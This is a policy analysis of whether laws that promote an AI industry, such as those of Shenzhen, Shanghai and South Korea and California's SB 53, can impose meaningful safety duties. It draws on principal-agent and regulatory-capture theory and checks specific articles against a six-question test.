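# Can laws that promote an AI industry also impose meaningful safety duties?

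## Promotional laws, safety duties and what makes a duty meaningful

A promotional statute is a law that aims to grow an industry, either as its stated purpose or in a substantial part of its text. The Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Shanghai each adopted one for artificial intelligence in 2022. South Korea's national AI law took effect in January 2026, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, has a smaller promotional part. All four also contain safety duties, which are legal requirements that a developer or provider act, or refrain from acting, to reduce harm.

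If a law both promotes the AI industry and imposes safety duties, a government trying to attract AI companies may not want to fine them. But a government that funds and hosts an industry may understand it better than one that only polices it, and a legislature may accept safety duties in a bill that also offers firms benefits.

### What the promotional half contains

The promotional tools are mostly ordinary industrial policy. In the *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress told city departments to supply public computing power to small and medium-sized firms, open public data in fields such as health and autonomous driving, and pool special funds for research, hiring and demonstration projects. Key projects can get favourable terms on land use and building height, and priority for energy quotas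 or a grid connection. Public bodies must take the lead in buying AI products, and with approval they may buy innovative ones without an open tender. The city also sets up real-world test sites.

In provisions like these, the subject of "shall" is usually a government department, so counting the "shalls" in a promotional statute shows little about what it requires of developers.

Governments also promote AI through measures with little or no safety content. South Korea's parliament passed a separate law to speed up AI data centre construction, as MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *South Korea passes special law to speed AI data-center expansion*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*, a support package from one part of Shenzhen, and described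 it as typical of what Chinese local governments, often competing with one another, offer AI companies.

### Three ways of joining promotion and safety

People who complain that a law "mixes" promotion and safety can mean that one text covers both, that one agency handles both, or that the law promotes the industry by relaxing the rules. A law can do one of these without the others.

South Korea's AI act is a clear case of promotion and safety duties sharing one text. In CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the purpose clause, an opening provision that sets out the law's aims, combines the protection of human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness". The contents page of the amended act, from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), has a chapter on fostering the industry (Articles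 13 to 26) next to one on ethics and trustworthiness (Articles 27 to 36). Officials and courts may use a purpose clause to interpret the rest of a law, so the wording could matter in a close case. But a shared text is a fairly loose connection, because one half may have been included simply to win votes for the other.

A dual mandate legally requires one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. South Korea's science ministry has this double role. Shenzhen made its industry bureau responsible for developing the AI sector and for the daily work of the ethics committee that assesses AI firms, according to CSET's translation of the *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). California split these roles in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The Government Operations Agency is responsible for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, while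 developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The CalCompute section does not operate until the legislature funds it. A dual mandate can also come from separate laws, since a ministry given both a subsidy act and a safety act would face the same conflict between promotion and safety.

Some laws promote the AI industry by relaxing regulation. Shenzhen lets firms run trials of low-risk products that have no national or local standard yet, provided they meet advanced international standards and stay out of areas such as national security and personal safety. Shanghai's departments may draw up a no-penalty list of minor violations, which lead to guidance or criticism instead of a fine. South Korea has a grace period after its law takes effect, during which the authority does not investigate or fine breaches. The US International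 Trade Administration says in *South Korea AI Basic Act* that this period lasts at least one year, with exceptions for serious harm such as loss of life.

Relaxed rules weaken safety enforcement by design for the breaches they cover, but it is unclear how far the leniency spreads. An exemption for minor breaches could leave enforcement against the most dangerous systems unchanged, and might even free inspectors to examine them.

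### Why frontier models are the hard case

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "Most capable" is awkward to put in a statute, so legislators often use a training-compute threshold, which applies a legal duty to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips working together would take just under four months.

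The threshold uses training computation as a proxy for a model's ability. The research group Epoch AI considers it a useful proxy because models trained with more computation tend to score higher on benchmarks. But it is imperfect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, better optimisation and new architectures as ways to gain capability without more computation, and favours thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, goes further in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), arguing that computation does not reliably predict risk and that South Korea should drop the criterion.

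These objections are stronger against using the threshold to measure danger than against using it to choose whom to examine. The threshold is practical for choosing whom to examine because a developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross it.

A law with a fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time without any vote to widen it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence, that 45 to 148 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead moved with the largest existing model and covered only models within a factor of ten of it, the median forecast would stay at about 15 models a year. More efficient training may, however, let some capable models stay below a fixed threshold.

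Frontier AI laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. The exact thresholds differ by statute. California's definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

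Regulating frontier models is a harder test for a promotional statute than consumer protection is. A consumer agency deals with many sellers and a steady flow of complaints, so it can see roughly whether its rules work. Frontier models come from few firms, and Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. Any penalty would hit a company that a promoting government knows by name and may have worked hard to attract.

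The harm is also rare and severe. An agency could go ten years without a catastrophe whether or not the duty did anything, so a clean record is weak evidence. Penalties after the event are a poor deterrent too. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of the damage in its own definition of catastrophe, and 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which the stricter duties apply. (Liability under other laws survives, and could cost a firm far more.)

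The state also learns much of what it knows from the developers it regulates. The developer runs the tests, sees the results and writes the frontier AI framework, the public document in which it explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow, so even full compliance would not prove that the law had changed anyone's behaviour.

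For these reasons, a law may work reasonably well on consumer matters and still do nothing about catastrophe. The International Trade Administration expects transparency to be the most immediate issue for foreign firms in South Korea, including notices that a service uses AI and labels on generated images, video and audio. Enforcing the labelling rules would be real enforcement, but we would learn little from it about the frontier duties in the same act.

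### The six-question test

Political science offers a useful starting point for telling binding duties from decorative ones. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) sorts the statements that govern behaviour into rules, norms and shared strategies. According to *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis* (Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues, 2009), a rule has five parts: an actor; a "must", "may" or "must not"; an action; a condition; and an "or else". Its example is a traffic law under which drivers must stop at red lights and the police ticket anyone who does not, which would be a norm without the ticket.

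Laws often state a duty without stating the penalty beside it, so a fair reader of a promotional statute looks for penalties elsewhere before concluding that its safety duties have none. Basurto and colleagues coded two ordinary American laws, a Georgia abortion statute and a section of a federal transport act, counting only sanctions that the text spelled out. They found explicit sanctions in only 4 of the 117 statements in the abortion statute and in none of the 128 in the transport section. Yet planning bodies could lose federal money if they ignored the transport act. *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) describes how European drafters, similarly, often spread the parts of one obligation over several sentences. South Korea's act also separates its safety duty, in Article 32, from its administrative fines, in Article 43.

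The condition also needs care. Two coders working independently on a sample of the transport act agreed on the conditions only 45% of the time. If trained readers with a shared manual disagree that often about when an obligation applies, a company's lawyers will be able to dispute it too.

The test used here keeps the grammar's actor, condition, action and sanction, and adds who checks compliance and whether the enforcer also promotes the industry. The example below applies the test to two invented clauses.

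| Question | "Enterprises shall observe ethical norms" | "A developer above threshold X shall report event Y within 15 days or pay up to Z" |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Every enterprise | Developers above X |
| What triggers it? | No event; it applies at all times | Event Y |
| What must they do? | Observe norms that the clause leaves undefined | File a report within 15 days |
| Who checks? | Unstated | Unstated |
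| What does a breach cost? | Unstated | Up to Z |
| Does the enforcer also promote the industry? | Unknown, as there is no named enforcer | Unknown, as there is no named enforcer |

On its own, the ethical-norms clause has almost no force. It could gain some if an agency published the norms and inspected firms against them, or if another law punished the same conduct. Shenzhen's regulations contain a similar clause, followed by a list of prohibited acts, but they leave punishment to the Civil Code and to national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights. It is therefore unclear what the local clause adds to those laws.

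The reporting clause is much better, but its value depends on what replaces the letters. X may be a threshold that no existing model meets. Y may be very narrow. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury or falls under another part of the definition. The 15-day reporting deadline there starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a firm that monitors its models badly will have less to report. Z is a maximum, and a court could set the penalty far below it. The penalty will also have little effect if nobody outside the company can learn that Y happened. Protecting employees who speak up, as SB 53 does, is one partial remedy.

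A deeper objection is that filing a report does not make a model safer. ITIF makes a version of this objection to South Korea's duties for "high-impact" AI (systems in areas such as health care, hiring and transport). It would replace self-assessments and documentation with measurable outcomes that each ministry sets for its own sector. This is sensible where errors are frequent enough to count, as with a system that screens job applicants. It works badly for catastrophes, because an agency would have to let several happen before it could calculate a rate. Frontier AI laws rely on plans, assessments and incident reports largely because there is little else to measure, so a firm can file every document on time and still be dangerous.

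A duty is meaningful here if the first five questions have definite answers in the law as a whole, including its penalty articles and any decrees under it, and if, under those answers, the duty applies to at least one real developer. The question about the enforcer's other job only helps identify possible problems. If a dual mandate counted as a failure, every law with one would fail by definition, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

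### Three questions that evidence can answer

The question of whether a promotional law can impose meaningful safety duties splits into three narrower ones: whether the duties are weakly written, whether they are weakly enforced, and whether promotion causes either weakness.

We can answer most of the question about wording by comparing the texts of different laws. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, puts that act's maximum administrative fine at 30 million won, or about $21,000. The maximum in California's law, which contains much less promotion, is nearly fifty times as high. The difference fits the worry about promotional statutes, but these are only two laws, from legal systems that differ in many other ways.

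Assessing enforcement requires records of investigations, orders, reports and fines, which are easy to misread. If there are no fines, firms may be complying, nobody may be checking, or the agency may have agreed not to act yet. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published its draft decree under the South Korean act, it announced a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it would actively help companies comply. A year without fines under that policy is no evidence of how the ministry will behave afterwards.

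Causation is the hardest of the three. A legislature may write both generous subsidies and weak duties because it fears losing AI companies, in which case deleting the subsidies would not strengthen the duties. An agency with a stake in the industry may also not always want less regulation, since it may want more authority over the industry as well as a bigger one. The South Korean ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation", but *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes the act's early move towards a broad, EU-style framework partly to the institutional incentives of the leading regulatory agency.

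Separating these explanations requires comparing the same regulator before and after it lost its promotional role, or comparing many regulators with and without such a role. AI law is too young to provide many such comparisons, but older industries such as nuclear power and aviation have longer records.

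## What theory predicts when one law or agency has both aims

To learn from an older regulator's record, we need to know what to look for. Economists have a standard model of a person with two duties, and it is a fairly good fit for an official who must both attract AI companies and police them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an "agent" who works for a "principal", as an employee works for an employer or an official for a government. The principal cannot see the agent's effort directly, only the results, and some results are much easier to measure than others.

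In one of their examples, a school pays teachers for test scores, and the teachers may then put more work into what the tests cover and less into encouraging curiosity or creative thinking. A government that both promotes and regulates AI has a similar difficulty, because it can count the firms that opened offices this year but not the accidents its rules prevented.

### The multitask model

Suppose an official spends *p* hours on promoting the industry and *s* hours on safety. Superiors reward promotion at a rate of *a* per hour and safety work at a rate of *b*, where the reward could be money, a larger budget or a better next job. The work costs the official C(*p* + *s*) in effort, which depends on the total hours and not on the split. The official then chooses *p* and *s* to make this as large as possible:

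*a* × *p* + *b* × *s* − C(*p* + *s*)

An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the official spends it on the task with the higher rate. If the rate for promotion, *a*, is larger than the rate for safety, *b*, the official does no safety work. The official will do both only if the rates are equal. A government that wants more safety work can therefore raise *b*, or lower *a* so that the official gives up less by moving time from promotion to safety.

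If nobody can measure safety work, *b* is zero whatever the government intends. The government can then get both tasks done only by setting *a* at zero too and paying a fixed salary. This works in the model because it assumes that people do some work without a bonus, and that someone who gains nothing by favouring either task will follow instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a home-repair contractor whose attention to detail is essential but unmeasurable. The best contract in their model has no bonus for finishing on time, even though the homeowner can easily check the date.

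### A worked example

Suppose an official has ten hours to divide between promotion and safety work. An hour of promotion is worth 3 to the public and earns the official 3. An hour of safety work is worth 4 to the public, but superiors notice it only a quarter of the time, so it earns the official 1 on average. Each hour moved from promotion to safety would give the public 1 more and the official 2 less. The official therefore spends all ten hours on promotion.

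| Situation | Reward per hour (promotion / safety) | Hours (promotion / safety) | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiors notice safety work a quarter of the time | 3 / 1 | 10 / 0 | 30 |
| They notice it half the time | 3 / 2 | 10 / 0 | 30 |
| They always notice it | 3 / 4 | 0 / 10 | 40 |
| Promotion earns the official nothing | 0 / 1 | 0 / 10 | 40 |
| Two officials work five hours each, on one task each | 3 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 35 |

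In this example, doubling the chance that superiors notice safety work has no effect, because the official switches only once they notice it more than 75% of the time. A government that improved its monitoring somewhat and saw no change in enforcement might wrongly conclude that monitoring was not the problem.

The switch is sudden because I assumed that each task earns a constant amount per hour. If each further hour of promotion earned 0.3 less than the one before, the official would spend seven hours on promotion and three on safety, and better monitoring would shift the balance gradually. Real agencies are presumably closer to this second case, although *Multitask principal-agent problems* (Bond and Gomes, 2009) finds that excessive concentration on some tasks is a problem in a broader class of models.

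Paying more for the safety work the government does notice would make the official's income depend heavily on luck. A reward of 16 for each noticed hour would average 4 per hour of safety work, but an official who dislikes risk would need extra pay for bearing it. Few governments could pay officials that way in any case.

Separating the jobs helps because the safety official has no promotion work to spend the time on instead. It works only if that official still puts in the hours for a reward of 1, which the example assumes. The jobs also have to be separate at higher levels. If both officials report to a director whom the mayor judges on firms attracted, the director has the same incentive to favor promotion and can move staff and money into it.

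Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that when an employer can divide many small tasks between two people, one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure. The other should do those that are hardest to measure and have weaker incentives. They concede that some tasks are hard to separate, since a factory worker can always work faster by taking less care. Licensing an AI test site may also be hard to split, because the same decision helps the firm and sets the safety conditions.

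The model assumes that the two tasks compete for the same time and that superiors reward what they can see, but not that the official is lazy or corrupt.

Measuring safety badly can also backfire. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2018) gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. An AI agency under pressure to show safety results could count the documents it received or the meetings it held, and both numbers could rise without any model becoming safer.

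### Careers, missions and agencies with several goals

Officials rarely earn bonuses. Tirole (1993) argues in *The Internal Organization of Government* that they work largely for their reputations, which can help them win a better post, a private-sector job or re-election. In one version of the model, performance is talent multiplied by effort. If future employers ignore safety results, officials have no career reason to work on safety. Without that effort, employers can't judge officials' talent from the results, so they are right to ignore them. An agency can stay in this state for years even though nobody chose it. The same model has another stable outcome, in which everyone expects officials to work on safety and they do.

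How an official with two goals divides effort depends largely on how outsiders judge talent. If one good result is enough to prove talent, the official does best by putting all the effort into one goal. If outsiders count only success at both, balancing the two can make sense.

In a "fuzzy" case, outsiders cannot tell which goal an official was pursuing, so they give less credit for success and less blame for failure. In the examples that Tirole and Mathias Dewatripont had worked out, officials made less effort as a result. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), a later article by Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Tirole, concludes that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, that uncertainty about the mission weakens them further, and that specialisation strengthens them.

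In the ten-hour example, the agency neglects safety but promotes the industry energetically. An agency with a fuzzy mission may instead do both jobs badly, and we could observe that difference.

The career model assumes that officials care about their next job and that whoever offers it will judge them on results. Both assumptions may fail in a ministry that promotes people by seniority. Professional norms also influence officials. Tirole notes that lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission emphasise the legal side of a case, while economists there emphasise the economic side. By the same reasoning, security engineers who want their peers' respect might take AI safety seriously even inside an industry ministry.

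Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the multitask model to US federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must keep unsafe drugs off the market and approve good ones quickly, and the National Park Service must protect the parks and let people enjoy them. Biber concludes that an agency will tend to neglect a goal if progress on it is hard to measure and pursuing it interferes with goals that are easier to measure. An agency may do this even if it shares the legislature's aims, because the legislature cannot be sure the agency shares them and so rewards the results it can measure.

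A theory of private employment may not carry over fully to government. Biber concedes that Congress has blunter tools than an employer, mainly hearings, budgets and changes to an agency's powers, and that using them takes legislators' time. I think this both complicates and weakens the prediction. If a ministry's budget barely depends on how many AI firms it attracts, then *a* is small, and its officials have little reason to neglect safety. A dual mandate should do the most damage where a government sets targets for investment or the number of companies and judges officials by them.

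Biber also describes alternatives to splitting the agency, in which a second agency comments on the first one's decisions or can block them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has a blocking role when other agencies' projects threaten endangered species. A power to block is likely to protect the neglected goal better than a right to comment, but it brings more litigation and delay.

### Regulatory capture

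Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Biber's argument does not depend on capture, and the problem Biber describes needs different remedies.

Tirole, drawing on work with Jean-Jacques Laffont, argues that capture is possible because officials know more than the legislature that appointed them. They can release the facts that suit an interest group and withhold the rest. For this to happen, officials need some discretion, and the group needs a stake in the decision and something to offer in return. Capture is also easier when the group is well organised. AI companies are few and know they have a stake, so they can organise more easily than the potential victims of a catastrophe, who are scattered and mostly unaware of the risk.

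A group also has more influence when it gains from an official's silence. In Tirole's example, a polluting project goes ahead only if an agency demonstrates that it is profitable, so environmentalists gain if the agency says nothing. Similarly, an AI developer gains from silence if it may release a model unless the agency shows that the model is dangerous, but silence delays the release if the developer must wait for the agency to confirm that the model is safe. Whether release is allowed by default may therefore matter as much as who runs the agency.

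An agency can be captured without a dual mandate. Even with no promotional role, it would depend on the few frontier developers for most of its information. Giving safety to a separate agency would solve the problem in the ten-hour example but might not reduce capture. Tirole's remedy is to limit officials' discretion with fixed rules, which means making less use of what they know. A dual mandate may make capture harder to detect, because an official who goes easy on a firm can cite a legal duty to promote the industry, and outsiders will struggle to tell favouritism from policy.

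### The case for combining the aims

**The promoting agency knows the industry better.** Christopher Carrigan's formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) supports a version of this argument. In the model, unclear priorities harm performance, but one agency can still do better than two when work toward the two goals needs coordination. Coordination is needed most in the same cases where unclear priorities do the most harm.

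The ten-hour example shows how much overlap the argument requires. Suppose that each hour of promotion also does some safety work, because a visit to discuss computing power reveals how a firm trains its models. If the overlap is worth more than 15 minutes of safety work per hour, an official who thinks only about promotion produces more public benefit than one who does only safety work. (At exactly 15 minutes, an hour of promotion is worth 3 plus a quarter of 4, which equals an hour of safety work.)

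The premise is that promotion teaches officials things that matter for safety. I find this plausible for an agency that allocates computing power and can see who plans a large training run, but much less so for one that arranges land and tax relief, since an official learns nothing from negotiating a lease about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A legal duty to share information might also give a separate safety agency most of the same benefit. And on Tirole's account, firms have most reason to capture the officials who are better informed.

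**Subsidies can be conditional on safe conduct.** This gives a promotional law a tool that a pure safety law lacks. A condition deters a firm only if the expected loss from breaking it exceeds what the firm would save. If a subsidy is worth $10 million, and officials detect a quarter of breaches and withdraw the money in half of those cases, the expected loss is $1.25 million. The firm must also need the money, so conditions are probably more useful against a start-up than against a rich frontier developer, which may be the greater danger.

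The threat to withdraw support may not be credible either. Tirole analyses a similar problem in public enterprises. Once a government has sunk money into a project, finishing it can look worthwhile even after costs have overrun, and managers who expect this have less reason to control costs. Tirole suggests threatening to transfer control to a stricter ministry that does not count all the project's benefits. A city could likewise let its safety office rather than its investment office decide when a firm loses its subsidy.

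*Incentives in Common Agency* describes a scheme of "contingent monitoring" that can lead an agent with several principals to treat competing tasks as complementary. The scheme works if the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as its wealth rises, which a city government could not easily check.

**A joint bill may pass where a safety bill would fail.** How much protection it can be expected to give depends on both its chance of passing and how much of the safety duty survives the bargaining. Suppose a strict safety bill has a 20% chance of passing, while a joint bill with half the protection has a 70% chance. The joint bill's expected protection is then 35% of the strict bill's full effect, compared with 20% for the strict bill. But a single concession can make a duty ineffective. If the compromise removes the penalty, or sets a threshold that no developer meets, the joint bill could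 pass easily and protect nobody.

Even a sound argument for a joint bill does not justify a joint agency. Legislators can offer the industry computing power in one chapter of a bill and have an attorney general enforce another, as California did. The argument's premise is hard to test because there is no vote to observe on a bill that was never introduced. The best evidence is probably what happened to separate safety bills in the same legislature and how the joint bill changed from draft to draft.

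**An industry may sell more if its safety record earns customers' trust.** Promoting the industry and regulating it are then partly the same job. This assumes that customers can recognise safe products, or that one firm's accident damages the rest. If accidents do damage other firms, that is a good reason for regulation, because each firm would like the others to pay for protecting the industry's reputation.

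The argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice, such as an unlabelled fake video or a biased hiring tool. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because buyers cannot see whether a developer prevented a rare disaster, and many of the victims would not be customers. Officials may also change jobs long before a reputation for safety brings benefits.

### What a purpose clause can change

Even if different agencies handle promotion and safety, a shared purpose clause could affect how courts read the safety duties. Judges disagree about how much weight a law's purpose deserves. Purposivists give priority to readings that advance that purpose, while textualists put the wording first (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

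The argument for giving weight to a purpose clause is that the legislature enacted it, unlike a speech or a committee report. Stack (2019), in *The Enacted Purposes Canon*, defends the US Supreme Court's principle that courts "cannot interpret statutes to negate their stated purposes", and argues that the principle also constrains agencies. Shobe (2019), in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, thinks that scholars have neglected these provisions and that courts should read them together with the rest of the statute.

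*King v. Burwell*, the 2015 case that Stack discusses, shows how much a law's purpose can affect its interpretation. The health insurance law at issue offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State". The Court allowed the credits on the federal exchange as well, partly because the opposite reading would have undermined the insurance markets that Congress set out to improve. The quoted words seem fairly plain, but the Court had to find them ambiguous in the context of the whole law before it could rely on purpose in this way.

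Most disputes over safety duties would turn on the same step. If a law requires "reasonable" measures against catastrophic risk, a developer could argue that a measure is unreasonable when it damages national competitiveness, and cite the purpose clause. If the law requires a report within 15 days, there is very little to interpret, and a general wish to grow the industry does not turn 15 days into 30. A clause with two aims also helps both sides. A South Korean regulator, for instance, could cite the reference to human rights in favour of a stricter reading. (The American cases do not bind Korean or Chinese courts, which have their own methods.)

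I expect purpose clauses to matter more before a case reaches court. An official who decides not to investigate can cite the promotional aim, and often nobody has the standing or the information to challenge that decision. Precise wording protects a duty less here than in court, because "must report within 15 days" binds the developer but may leave the agency free to ignore a late report.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

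The theories sometimes lead to the same expectation, but they disagree often enough to test:

- If competition for officials' time is the problem, an agency that loses its promotional role but keeps its staff, budget and powers should carry out more safety work. If several agencies made this change and their inspections and orders stayed flat, the multitask explanation would be in trouble. Capture could still explain the result.
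- A dual-mandate agency should enforce easily checked duties, such as labelling and filing deadlines, much more than duties that require judgment, such as whether a risk assessment was adequate. Agencies with one mission probably do this too, so the test is whether the gap is larger under a dual mandate.
- Enforcement should weaken when pressure to attract firms rises, for example after a rival city announces a larger subsidy, even if firms' conduct has not changed. If enforcement stayed steady through several such episodes, officials' rewards probably depend less on promotion than the model assumes.
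- If fuzzy missions are the main problem, dual-mandate agencies should be worse at promotion as well as safety. Energetic promotion beside weak enforcement would count against this and in favour of the ten-hour example.
- If shared knowledge outweighs the conflict, promoting agencies should find hazards earlier than separate safety agencies with similar budgets and powers. Finding them and then failing to act would support only half of the argument.
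- Developers should win arguments from a promotional purpose clause mainly over vague terms. A series of rulings that excused missed numerical deadlines because the law also aims to grow the industry would show that I have underestimated these clauses.

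## The texts of the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations

Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their AI regulations about three weeks apart in 2022. Shanghai's has 72 articles and took effect on 1 October, and Shenzhen's has 73 and took effect on 1 November. Nearly all the safety duties are in the governance chapters, which contain ten articles in Shenzhen's regulation and seven in Shanghai's. Many of those articles apply to officials or trade associations. Only about four articles in each regulation contain rules that an AI company could violate.

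### Shenzhen's safety duties

Article 6 makes the industry bureau the lead department on AI and makes 19 other departments responsible for work "related to the development of the AI industry" (CSET's translation). These include the police, the market regulator and the cyberspace office, which oversees online content. They keep their protective duties under other laws, but Article 6 gives no department a purely protective role.

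Article 10 requires city departments to supervise AI in an "inclusive and prudent" way, on the principle of encouraging innovation. Chinese officials use the phrase to mean giving a new kind of business room to grow before they impose strict rules on it. The wording closely follows Article 55 of a national regulation on the business environment, in force since 2020, but Article 55 also requires officials to ensure quality and safety. An official could cite Article 10 as a reason not to open a case, although it does not make any harmful conduct legal.

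Promotion also gets more publicity than safety. The industry bureau must publish a yearly report on its progress with the city's AI development plan and publicise the industry's achievements. Nobody has to report on the work of the ethics committee, which the same bureau runs from day to day. The committee is supposed to supervise how companies follow ethical norms, but it has no stated power to demand documents or stop a product. The city encourages people to report violations to the industry bureau or to trade associations. In the multitask model, officials neglect work that their superiors cannot see, and under these provisions superiors see little of the safety work.

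Article 66 requires an advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk uses of AI. It does not specify which uses are high-risk, or whether the developer, an official or an outside tester does the assessment. The city government was to settle such details in separate measures. The missing definition also affects the trials of low-risk products that Article 44 allows, because officials need to distinguish low risk from high risk to decide which products qualify.

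Article 72 contains the broadest duty. Anyone who researches or applies AI must review their products and services against ethical and security norms and assess the risks to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. Its second paragraph prohibits seven kinds of conduct, such as discriminating against users or endangering their health. The article ends with a sanction for violating "the preceding paragraph".

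In the Chinese original, the Shenzhen legislature's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), that paragraph is the list of prohibitions, so the sanction does not cover the duty to assess risks. An official could argue that failing to assess risks falls under the last item on the list, which prohibits other violations of laws, regulations and ethical norms. But the sanction clause only refers to the Civil Code and other laws, so the official would still have to find a penalty for that failure there. China's personal information law requires impact assessments for some uses of personal data, but it has no similar requirement for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

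### Shanghai's safety duties

The city's English version, Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022), has no penalty clause and mentions penalties only in Article 65, which provides for the no-penalty list.

The same article contains what could have been the strictest duty in either city. High-risk products and services go on a list and face a compliance review under "the principle of necessity, legitimacy and controllability". A reviewer applying the necessity principle could reject a well-tested product as unnecessary. If the review took place before release, it would also go further than California's SB 53, which does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. But Article 65 does not specify which products are covered, who reviews them or what happens if they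 fail. It left the municipal government to write the procedures later.

Shanghai's ethics committee is a panel of experts that drafts guidelines, advises departments and assesses the risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety. It does not supervise companies. Several other safeguards are voluntary. Under Article 16, the city "encourages" companies to submit evaluation reports on algorithm models that involve public interests and to explain how those models work. Shenzhen's Article 71 requires a plain explanation of algorithms used in public decisions and in commercial fields that affect the public interest.

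Article 67 lists prohibitions much like Shenzhen's. Article 68 is more specific and requires companies that offer biometric identification, such as face recognition, to adopt secure technical safeguards and manage their algorithms, under the supervision of the cyberspace office.

The table below applies the six-question test to the main duties.

| Duty | Whom does it bind? | What triggers it? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | Does the enforcer also promote AI? |
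|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, Art. 66: high-risk uses | Unclear | A "high-risk" use, with no definition | Prior assessment and risk warnings | City government and departments | None stated | Yes |
| Shenzhen, Art. 72: risk review | Anyone who researches or applies AI | Possible harm to public or private interests | Review products and assess risks | Ethics committee, for the ethical norms | None stated | Yes |
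| Shenzhen, Art. 72: prohibitions | Anyone who researches or applies AI | Any AI activity | Avoid seven kinds of conduct | Agencies that enforce other laws | Whatever those laws provide | Varies |
| Shanghai, Art. 65: high-risk products | Unclear | A place on the city's list | Undergo a compliance review | Unstated | None stated | Unknown |
| Shanghai, Art. 67: prohibitions | Anyone who researches, develops or applies AI | Any AI activity | Avoid six kinds of conduct | "Relevant departments" | None stated, but other laws may apply | Varies |
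| Shanghai, Art. 68: biometrics | Biometric service providers and their technical suppliers | Offering the service | Adopt safeguards and manage algorithms | Cyberspace office and other departments | None stated, but other laws may apply | Partly |

The prohibitions come closest to passing the tests for a meaningful safety duty. A company that leaks personal data or defrauds its customers can face penalties, but these come from national law and would apply without the city regulations. The cities' own duties, to assess risks and review high-risk products, fail the cost test and usually at least one other. None of them mentions a training-compute threshold or catastrophic risk, so a frontier developer has the same vague duties as a maker of shopping apps. The omission is unsurprising, since the cities adopted both texts before ChatGPT was released.

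### What happened to the promised measures

Detailed measures from the two cities could have made the high-risk duties much stronger. Neither government appears to have published these measures by December 2026, although an obscure departmental document could exist.

The promotional halves did get follow-up documents. One is the Shanghai government office's *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024), a plan to carry out the regulation. It aims for more than 100 exaflops (10^20 operations a second) of AI computing capacity in the city by the end of 2025. In principle, a single training run using all of that capacity at full speed could reach California's 10^26 threshold in under 12 days. The city was planning for frontier-scale computing without any duty specific to frontier models.

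In Shenzhen, the Qianhai zone authority's subsidy policy, *关于支持人工智能高质量发展高水平应用的若干措施* (2024), also cites the city's regulation. It offers AI companies 60 yuan per square metre of office space a month for three years, capped at 3 million yuan a year and at half the rent they pay. Companies that increase their research spending can get up to 5 million yuan more.

This difference in follow-up is better evidence of the cities' priorities than the wording of the regulations, because both cities also left much of the promotional half vague. Officials then worked out the rents, bonuses and computing targets.

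Shanghai's no-penalty list for AI does not seem to have appeared either. The clause probably changed little, because the city already used such lists widely. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Companies given pass on minor breaches* (2019) reports an official list of 34 minor violations across several industries, including misstated advertisements and faulty firefighting equipment. The Shanghai industry commission, which leads on AI, has a general list, *上海市经济和信息化领域轻微违法行为依法不予行政处罚清单* (2023), whose first item is unauthorised radio use and which is valid until May 2028. It is based on the national law on administrative penalties, so the commission did not need the AI regulation to issue it.

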